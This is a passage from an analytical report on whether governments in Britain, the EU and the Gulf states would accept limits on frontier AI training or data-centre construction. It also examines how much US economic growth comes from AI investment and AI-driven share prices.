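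Ministers presented growth as one reason for the bill, which DSIT said was meant to protect the public from the most powerful models and to provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". Clifford had also argued that clear rules encourage companies to invest, and had called for Britain to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models.

The bill had still not appeared in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. By the plan's first anniversary, the government was not planning any dedicated AI legislation, and *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (Hersey, 2026) found the least progress on the plan's regulatory aims. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), Kendall announced plans to use a different bill, the Regulating for Growth Bill, to let companies test AI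 products under relaxed rules. She argued that the countries that adopt a new technology most widely gain the most from it.

It is plausible that ministers dropped the frontier bill to protect investment, but this is an inference. The law firm BCLP inferred from the Action Plan in January 2025 that AI regulation would have to support growth, and Hansen blames the Starmer government's enthusiasm for deregulation. The closest ministerial statement is Kendall's remark in January 2026 that "we don't stymie business with unnecessary red tape", but she was describing Britain's general approach, not explaining the missing bill. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, which would be a diplomatic reason as well as a commercial one.

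In autumn 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave different reasons for not legislating. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, since developers can train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution.

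If Narayan is right about the infrastructure, a British ban on training frontier models would stop little that now happens in the country, so existing economic reliance would be a poor explanation for refusing one. Ministers might still fear that a ban would drive away companies such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London and could move researchers abroad. They might also think a ban pointless while companies can train the same models in America.

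Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligent AI. The bill would also let ministers restrict systems that might lead to superintelligence, which could in effect halt some frontier training. According to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to get far without government support. Ministers have also rejected a proposed "kill switch" for shutting down models in an emergency.

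Burnham has since become more concerned about the danger. In late November he warned of "huge risks" from frontier models that were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", but repeated that AI could drive growth, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributed this change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from officials at the AI Security Institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now plans to seek common safeguards during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before it introduces a domestic law. This would postpone the British bill again, and would also suit a country worried about losing investment, because common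 rules would give companies less reason to go elsewhere.

### The European Union

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, turned to AI for similar economic reasons. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former central banker Mario Draghi blamed low productivity for most of the gap between European and American incomes, and a weak technology sector for much of Europe's slower productivity growth. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres meant for training advanced models. The total combines public money with private pledges, so, like the British totals, it does not measure how much has been built.

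A halt to frontier training would remove the main purpose of the gigafactories, though their operators could still use them for inference. The EU's plan is more exposed in this respect than the British growth zones, which the government did not design mainly for training.

Unlike Britain, the EU already has a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. It imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. It also proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the *National Law Review*. It moved the deadlines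 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

EU officials openly gave competitiveness as a reason for relaxing AI regulation, which British ministers have not done for their missing bill. The postponed duties concern how companies design and supervise particular uses of AI, and would not have stopped anyone from training or running a model or building a data centre. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone those. The delay shows that the EU will reduce the cost of complying with AI rules for the sake of its economy, but it is weak evidence that the EU would refuse a pause. The late standards would have been a reason to postpone the duties even if nobody had expected AI to bring growth.

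## The Gulf states: compute deals and state investment funds

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, state-backed companies are building data centres to sell computing power at home and abroad, and state funds own shares in the American companies that train frontier models. Both governments would lose money if the world limited compute. But they need US approval to buy chips for the data centres, so Washington could press them to accept a limit.

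### What each side gets

Gulf governments want income that does not depend on oil. Saudi Arabia's cabinet declared 2026 the Year of AI, and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* describes AI as a way for the country to diversify its economy. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and large investment funds, but neither makes advanced chips.

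AI may also make the oil business more profitable. In November 2026 the Emirati state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC expects to prepare in hours plans that could previously take months. A halt to frontier training would not remove that benefit.

The United States and its companies get capital, energy and customers. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the US Department of Commerce noted that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for American cloud companies to serve them with short delays. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years, or $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its annual GDP. In *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors* (2026), the UAE Embassy claims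 the country is well ahead of its first-year targets. The pledge also covers energy, aviation, manufacturing and health care, so it does not measure Gulf spending on AI.

### The UAE campus and Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans for a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. It is to have 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, fifty times the initial capacity planned for Britain's first AI Growth Zone. The builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. American companies will help run the campus, and the two governments reserved its compute for large US cloud companies and other approved providers.

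The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after OpenAI's American project. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reported in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026.

The Commerce Department's emphasis on short delays suggests that much of the campus is for inference, because users notice delays when waiting for an answer, while training can take place far from any customer. A halt to frontier training would therefore leave much of the campus's stated purpose intact, although OpenAI might have wanted to train models there too. A ban on building data centres would stop nearly all of the campus from being built.

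In October 2025, G42 had no confirmed completion dates beyond the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, according to Varghese in *New update on Stargate UAE*. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reported that by February 2026 the contractor had put up the buildings and was installing mechanical and electrical systems. In June the UAE Embassy promised 500 MW by the end of the year, but in September NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, which draws on Reuters, still listed only 200 MW as due in 2026. That first phase, which is 4% of the planned campus, was almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

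Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that, at full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

The cost is also unclear. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the 5 GW campus would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). NDTV Profit reports that the 1 GW cluster alone would cost $30 billion. Its figure is more plausible, since OpenAI and its partners expect to spend $500 billion on about 10 GW in the United States. If it is right, the full campus would cost several times the minister's figure.

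### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025. At the time, Humain and Nvidia planned to build up to 500 MW of capacity over five years. Humain now aims for 1.7 GW in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

Humain already has customers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that the company's Nvidia-based cloud serves Saudi government bodies and businesses, and that a second system, with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, is running. The software company Adobe is moving some of its AI work to a third, which uses Qualcomm chips. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon was ready to launch a separate cloud project in the kingdom in 2026.

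In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia systems, only about a twentieth of the capacity it wants in 2027. The first 14 MW, with about 6,000 chips, was due by the end of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027. Humain has set aside 50 MW for an American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

Humain is also developing a site at Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea, where 100 MW is under construction. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that from late 2027. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on money from the company's owner, the state fund. He plans to sign up customers before building and use their contracts to attract outside investors. The Saudi state carries most of the risk so far, but if he succeeds, private investors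 would bear some of the losses from a limit on compute.

### American approval for the chips

In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports to most countries. That month it reached a preliminary deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, Silicon UK reported. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

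The first large approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. The Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The research firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kW. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 68 MW, a third of the first phase of Stargate UAE. G42 (2025) nevertheless welcomed the approval as a move "from planning to deployment".

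The UAE obtained far better terms in July 2026, under a rule called *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Three groups can now import advanced AI chips into the country without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and their subsidiaries.

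Other importers still need a licence or approval by name, so the law firm Squire Patton Boggs disputes reports that Washington has removed its licensing requirements. The expiry date also gives the US government strong leverage over G42, because G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they have not become American companies by then. People quoted in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* say G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American shareholders.

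In return, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia does not have the same status, and Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern country does, including Israel.

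| | UAE campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
| Chips approved for the local company | Up to 35,000 in November 2025; no fixed number from July 2026 to April 2027 | Up to 35,000 in November 2025 |
| National pledge to invest in the US, all sectors | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
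| Progress by autumn 2026 | First 200 MW almost finished | Several smaller systems serving customers; 100 MW under construction at Neom |

### State funds as shareholders

Gulf governments also own part of the American AI industry. Frontier developers needed more money than venture capital firms could easily provide, and the Gulf funds had oil wealth to invest. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. MGX bought shares in OpenAI that October. In December, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested in Elon Musk's company xAI. The Qatari fund joined a funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, shortly before Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI.

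The funds have bought into data centres as well. MGX, which was one of the four initial shareholders in the American Stargate project, joined BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft in October 2025 in a $40 billion agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. Two months later the Canadian investor Brookfield and a subsidiary of the Qatari fund announced a $20 billion venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and elsewhere.

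These shares expose Gulf governments to losses from a training halt that their own data centres might avoid. The price of a share in OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the profits investors expect from future models, so it could fall sharply if training stopped, even while data centres in Abu Dhabi were full of paying inference customers. A ban on new data centres would block the unbuilt parts of the UAE campus but make finished data centres, such as Aligned's, scarcer and perhaps more valuable.

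Investors may also gain influence over the companies. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek Gulf money and warned that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf governments some soft power over the company. He did not report that any fund had tried to influence its safety policy. A minority shareholder with no special rights would have little formal say.

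A fall in AI shares would also have different political effects in the Gulf, because voters cannot remove the ruling families of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But Sheikh Tahnoon, who advises the UAE's president on security, also controls G42 and chairs MGX, so the loss would affect him directly. He might oppose a limit on compute more firmly than an elected politician whose voters hold a few technology shares in their pensions. However, a ruler who decided to accept a limit would not have to worry about the next election.

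### The Iran war

In 2026 the UAE fought alongside the United States in a war against Iran. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and hit another in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE could be a target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The war did not stop construction. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", though he had an interest in reassuring customers. But the war led the government to reconsider the later phases, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. NDTV Profit reported that officials were also considering missile interceptors, blast-resistant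 concrete and extra backup power, and might put the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

All this would make Emirati computing power more expensive, and some customers may prefer a safer location. Yet the government would evidently rather pay for protection than abandon the project, which suggests that it would not readily accept a ban on construction either. The sensitive data it wants to protect includes military information, so its reasons are not purely economic.

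The war also improved the UAE's access to chips. Emirati officials had lobbied for better terms since the Biden administration. They approached the White House again after the war began, and the Commerce Department eased the rules, citing the UAE's support in the war.

### Could Washington make the Gulf accept a limit?

The United States has already used access to chips to change Emirati policy. Under American pressure, G42 promised in 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware and by early 2024 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. The company's decision to give up existing business ties for American technology is the closest precedent for accepting a limit on compute. It was a smaller sacrifice than a compute limit would be, because G42 could expect to grow faster as a result.

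US influence would be greatest over a ban on new data centres, because they cannot open without chips. Senator Sanders's bill would use this influence through an export ban, which Congress could impose without the Gulf states' agreement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would then have to adopt comparable laws or do without American chips.

A training halt would require control over chips already in the Gulf, which an export ban would come too late to stop. The US government could order American companies not to train frontier models at Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Inspectors could also build on the existing conditions on security and customer checks, although these are meant to keep chips from China and do not measure training runs. Humain's data centres would be harder to control, because a Saudi company runs many of them.

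China is the main weakness in this strategy. If the United States stopped training or construction alone, Gulf companies could try to buy Chinese chips, and American developers would have a reason to move work to the region. If China also accepted the limit, as it would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, neither option would be of much use.

The UAE has influence in Washington too. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by Trump's family. MGX later used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. When the July 2026 rule promised MGX favourable treatment, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The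 White House has denied any conflict of interest.

The US government has so far used its control of chips to obtain investment and military support from Gulf governments and to distance them from China. It has never asked any of them to limit compute, so how they would respond is uncertain. Still, the evidence suggests that they could not block a limit that Washington and Beijing both wanted, because they depend on foreign chips and had little capacity in operation in late 2026. Their influence will grow if they come close to their targets for 2030.

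The deals have more effect on whether Washington would want a limit at all. A ban on American data centres would put the UAE's matching investments at risk, and a training halt would reduce the value of shares that Gulf funds hold alongside American investors. Gulf money therefore gives the US government more reason to avoid a pause, though probably not much more, because American companies pay for most of their data centres themselves.

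## How much economic growth comes from AI investment

The argument that governments depend on AI investment holds only if that investment is adding to economic growth now. Economists have tried hardest to measure this in the United States, where their estimates range from about zero to 92% of growth. Most of the disagreement comes from what they count as AI spending and whether they subtract imported chips.

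### How statisticians divide up growth

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up what households, businesses and government spend, add exports and subtract imports. A spending category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. In its first estimate of US GDP for the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reported that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 1.6%. Consumer spending makes up about 68% of GDP, so it added about 1.1 percentage points to growth. Business equipment is only about 5% of GDP, but spending on it grew at a 17.2% annual rate and added almost 0.9 points.

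Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the spending figures include foreign goods. If an American company pays $30,000 for a chip made in Taiwan and $10,000 to the American electricians who install it, statisticians record $40,000 of investment and subtract $30,000 of imports, leaving the $10,000 of work done in the United States. The subtraction appears under imports, so anyone who looks only at the investment figures will count the Taiwanese chip as American growth.

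Zahn makes the opposite mistake in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*, writing that AI probably pushed down the first GDP figure for the third quarter of 2026 because technology companies imported so many chips. Importing a chip doesn't in itself make GDP smaller, because subtracting imports only cancels an amount that statisticians have already counted as investment.

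### Where Sacks's 75% comes from

Sacks's 75% follows from official figures, reported by Bove, on investment in information processing equipment, software, and research and development. In the first quarter of 2026, this investment contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2.0% growth, or 76%. The arithmetic is right, but the same method also attributes large shares of growth to other parts of the economy.

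| First quarter of 2026, first estimate | Contribution (points) | As a share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 1.08 | 54% |
| Private investment | 1.48 | 74% |
| Exports | 1.32 | 66% |
| Government | 0.73 | 37% |
| Imports | −2.62 | −131% |
| GDP | 2.0 | 100% |

The shares add up to about 230% before imports are subtracted, so Sacks could have said with as much justification that exports made up two-thirds of growth.

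Imports rose mainly because of computers and their parts. BEA used import data to estimate companies' investment in computers, according to the technical notes to its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). The same shipments raised both investment and imports, but Sacks's figure includes only the investment. BEA based its estimate of software investment on a "judgmental trend", so that part of the 1.52 points was also uncertain.

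The categories are too broad as well. James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, points out that information processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. He also notes in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) that the figures for computers include ordinary office machines. Research and development covers work on new drugs, and much business software has nothing to do with AI.

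Even when AI's contribution to growth is measured correctly, its share of growth can be misleading, because the share also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. The same 1.52 points would be 38% of growth if the economy grew by 4%, and 760% if it grew by 0.2%. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) puts growth at 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

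Revisions have a similar effect. In May, BEA (2026) cut its estimate of first-quarter growth from 2.0% to 1.6%. In June it raised the estimate to 2.1%, mainly because it revised imports down (BEA, *GDP (Third Estimate)*, 2026). If the contribution had stayed at 1.52 points, Sacks's share would have risen from 76% to 95% and then fallen to 72% within two months, so a contribution in percentage points is more informative than a share.

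### Estimates that leave imports in

The highest well-known estimate came from Jason Furman, who calculated that information processing equipment and software supplied 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. In his post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, he added that these categories were 4% of GDP and that the rest of the economy had grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%. He did not subtract imports. Official figures at the time put growth in that half-year at about 1.6%, and later revisions raised it to about 2%. If his categories' contribution did not change, their share of growth would now be about 72%.

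The investment bank Jefferies used similar categories and attributed 44% of GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to data centres, information processing equipment and software. These accounted for $193 billion of the $438 billion increase, according to Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*. Jefferies's share is lower than Furman's largely because it includes the third quarter, when the economy grew quickly. Jefferies also attributed 61% of growth to consumer spending, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

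For the same three quarters, Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth rate to AI-related sectors, or 12% of growth (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). Jefferies's estimate of 44% amounts to 1.1 percentage points, nearly four times as much.

### Estimates net of imports

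Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, Gizmodo reports. His reason, quoted by Futurism, was that the United States imports most AI equipment. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* describes Goldman's view as perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers, though Morningstar considers it incomplete.

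In September 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, or about 0.3 points of growth a year, but that official GDP included only $45 billion of it, or 0.1 points a year (Fortune, 2025). If they are right, official GDP misses some American production, and a halt to AI investment would do more damage than the GDP figures would show.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by three Federal Reserve Board economists, gives a more transparent calculation. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the economists add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They leave out research and development and some other equipment included in Sacks's figure. They then subtract net imports (imports minus exports) of computers, peripherals and parts.

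Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, about 35% of the 2.1% growth rate. The figure was about 1.18 points before a 0.45-point correction for imports. Imports therefore account for somewhat more than half of the gap between this estimate and Sacks's 1.52 points, and the choice of categories accounts for the rest. Imports mattered even more in the fourth quarter of 2025, when AI-related spending added 0.75 points before the correction and only 0.14 after it.

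Soto and colleagues warn that the calculation rests on strong assumptions, and their import correction is probably incomplete. AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited by Axios. Only about half of these goods were computer hardware. The rest included electrical and cooling equipment for data centres and power facilities. The Trump administration has shielded many AI-related imports from its broad tariffs, so the tariffs have hindered AI investment less than they might have.

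Knightley measured growth over a full year, which avoids the large swings between quarters. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the broadest set of technology categories accounted for 50.2% of growth. Counting only computers and software reduced the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips reduced it further to 36%. He adjusted the imports for rising chip prices, because GDP growth measures changes in quantity. He then rounded down to "around a third", since some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. The economy grew a little over 2% that year, so a third of that growth is about 0.7 percentage points.

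Furman's later estimate was 0.6 to 0.7 points, so three calculations that allow for imports put the contribution for 2026 at roughly 0.7 points. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) gives a lower estimate. It finds that imports of computers and chips roughly cancel out investment in information equipment and software, except in the second quarter. But it probably subtracts too much, because it includes imports that American companies use for other purposes or export again.

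| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information equipment, software | No | 92% |
| Jefferies | First three quarters of 2025 | Data centres, information equipment, software | No | 44%, or 1.1 points |
| Pantheon | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related sectors | Not stated | 12%, or 0.3 points |
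| Hatzius (Goldman Sachs) | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About zero |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Software, data centres, power, computers | Yes, for computers and parts | 0.14 points |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | Information equipment, software, research | No | 76%, or 1.52 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power, computers | Yes, for computers and parts | 35%, or 0.73 points |
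| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Yes | About a third, or 0.7 points |

All the estimates for 2025 that account for imports are low, so the "nearly half" that Sacks cited in November 2025 was probably much too high.

### The latest figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November. BEA's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%, the fastest in six years, and that the upward revision to business investment was mostly related to AI. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at a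 rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

Yet equipment's share of growth fell from 44% in the first quarter to about a quarter in the third, even though companies were increasing their spending faster. All business equipment, whether for AI or not, is about 5% of GDP and would have added about 1.1 percentage points to third-quarter growth before subtracting imports. Its share fell because consumer spending grew at a rate of 4.2%, enough to supply about two-thirds of growth. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, said that the AI boom supports the economy but is "not the only thing driving economic growth" (quoted in Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

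Imports subtracted 2.58 points in the same quarter, though this total covers all goods and services. If AI investment fell, chip makers in Asia would therefore bear some of the loss, rather than American producers. Knightley told Khaleej Times that slower growth in technology investment would reduce the drag from trade, "so it wouldn't be a disaster".

### What would have happened without the boom

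Even measuring AI's contribution perfectly would not show how much slower the economy would have grown without AI investment. Without it, technology companies would have borrowed less, which would have kept interest rates lower for everyone else. Data centres would have used less electricity, so power prices would have been lower. Some of the builders and electricians working on data centres would have worked on other projects. Furman cautioned against reading his 92% figure as the growth the country would have lost, according to Fortune (2025).

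The weakness of other investment suggests that AI displaced a good deal of it. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row, through the first quarter of 2026, and Knightley thinks AI spending "effectively cannibalised" it. Edwards reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, spending on computer and communications equipment rose by 61% while spending on other equipment fell by 17%.

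But some of this investment would have fallen anyway. Chip factory construction has declined as a 2022 federal subsidy programme ended. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey writes that data centres squeezed it out. Boston 25 News instead attributes the fall to high mortgage rates, which have causes besides AI, such as inflation.

Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle tried to measure the displacement in August 2026, as Axios (2026) reported. They found that it happens in several ways:

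- Technology companies, and the businesses that buy AI services from them, cut other technology spending. This has little effect on GDP because it mostly moves money around.
- Builders move workers and machinery to data centres, where gross profit margins are more than twice those on non-technology projects.
- Heavy borrowing for AI has raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points, which may have reduced their investment by about $10 billion.

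That $10 billion is less than 2% of the roughly $600 billion that Rindels and Mericle expect companies to invest in AI in 2026. The figure covers only the effect of borrowing costs, so total displacement is larger. Still, they conclude that claims of a very large contribution to growth and of widespread displacement are both "exaggerated". The two conclusions are consistent because companies buy so much of their AI equipment abroad that the boom uses fewer American workers and materials than its size suggests, and leaves more for other industries.

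The Federal Reserve also affects how much other spending would replace lost AI investment. In late November 2026, inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and investors expected it to raise interest rates in December. A fall in AI investment would have reduced the need to raise rates, and that would have helped home builders and other borrowers. If the economy had already been weak and interest rates near zero, the Federal Reserve could have done less to make up for the loss.

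### What a sudden stop would remove

A small industry can supply most of a country's growth. For example, an economy might produce $100 billion a year, including $2 billion of data centres. If data-centre production doubles to $4 billion and everything else grows by $0.5 billion, data centres supply 80% of growth but are about 4% of the economy. If data-centre production stays at $4 billion the following year, it adds nothing to growth, although companies are building as much as before.

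In August 2025, the research firm Renaissance Macro estimated that AI data centres had added more to US economic growth so far that year than consumer spending had, according to Fortune. Consumer spending is two-thirds of US GDP, while AI investment was about 2% in 2026.

If companies kept building data centres at the current pace but stopped increasing it, the US would lose AI investment's contribution to growth net of imports, about 0.7 percentage points a year. That figure may be too high, because the estimates by Soto and colleagues and by Knightley include growth in all software investment, and much of that growth would continue.

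A complete stop, such as a strictly enforced ban on building data centres, would also remove existing production. The best starting point for estimating that loss is AI investment's share of GDP, less imports. If three-quarters of the 2% of GDP spent on AI investment goes on imports, as Furman thinks, American production for AI investment is about 0.5% of GDP. If only half goes on imports, it is about 1%. The US economy has been growing by a little over 2% a year, so losing this production and its expected growth would slow the economy sharply but probably would not, on its own, make it shrink.

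Lower interest rates and freed-up workers would make up for some of the loss, but only gradually. An electrician laid off from a data centre might need months to find work elsewhere, and a home builder needs time to plan new projects. The figures net of imports are therefore a reasonable guide to the first months of a construction ban, but probably overstate its cost over several years.

A halt to frontier training would threaten this production only indirectly, by lowering the profits that investors expect. The Economic Policy Institute thinks AI capital expenditure would "evaporate" if expected profits changed radically, and that a fall in the stock market would pull down much of it. Even then, the economy would probably shrink only if lower share prices or reduced lending also cut spending outside the AI industry.

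## How AI share prices support household spending

Consumer spending makes up most of US GDP, so a small change in it can matter as much as a large change in data-centre construction. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, and enthusiasm for AI has raised their value. Josh Bivens thinks these gains have supported the economy more than AI capital expenditure has, but are more fragile than that expenditure. If he is right, a pause that left every data centre running could still damage the US economy by making investors less hopeful.

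### From share prices to spending

The wealth effect begins when investors expect higher profits from AI and bid up share prices. Households that own shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, become richer on paper. Some then save less of their income and spend more because their retirement savings have grown. Others sell some shares and spend the money.

A household with $500,000 in shares gains $100,000 if prices rise by 20%. The standard estimate is that households spend an extra two cents a year for each dollar their shares gain, which here comes to $2,000 a year. The estimate is low partly because wealthy people own most shares, and their incomes already cover most of what they want to buy.

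Like data-centre construction, this spending adds to growth only when it increases, so share prices must keep rising for the wealth effect to keep adding to growth. A pause could end that contribution just by stopping share prices from rising.

In January 2026, Federal Reserve officials generally agreed that consumer spending was "importantly supported by gains in household wealth", according to the minutes reproduced in TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2026). Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026) reports that in June most of them credited stock-market gains and tax refunds with supporting spending, especially by richer households. Both statements are judgements, not measurements, and the June one does not separate the effect of share gains from that of refunds.

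In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens roughly estimates that AI-related investment added about 0.35 percentage points more to growth in the first half of 2025 than such investment normally does. When he adds the wealth effect and rounds up generously, the total is close to one point for the year, a little less than the institute's other estimate. Share prices therefore account for at most about 0.65 points.

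### Who owns the shares

The wealthiest 1% of American households hold nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half hold 2%, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. Total household wealth would therefore be roughly $180 trillion, and the $40 trillion in shares would be a little over a fifth of it.

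In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through retirement accounts. But the wealthiest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the total value.

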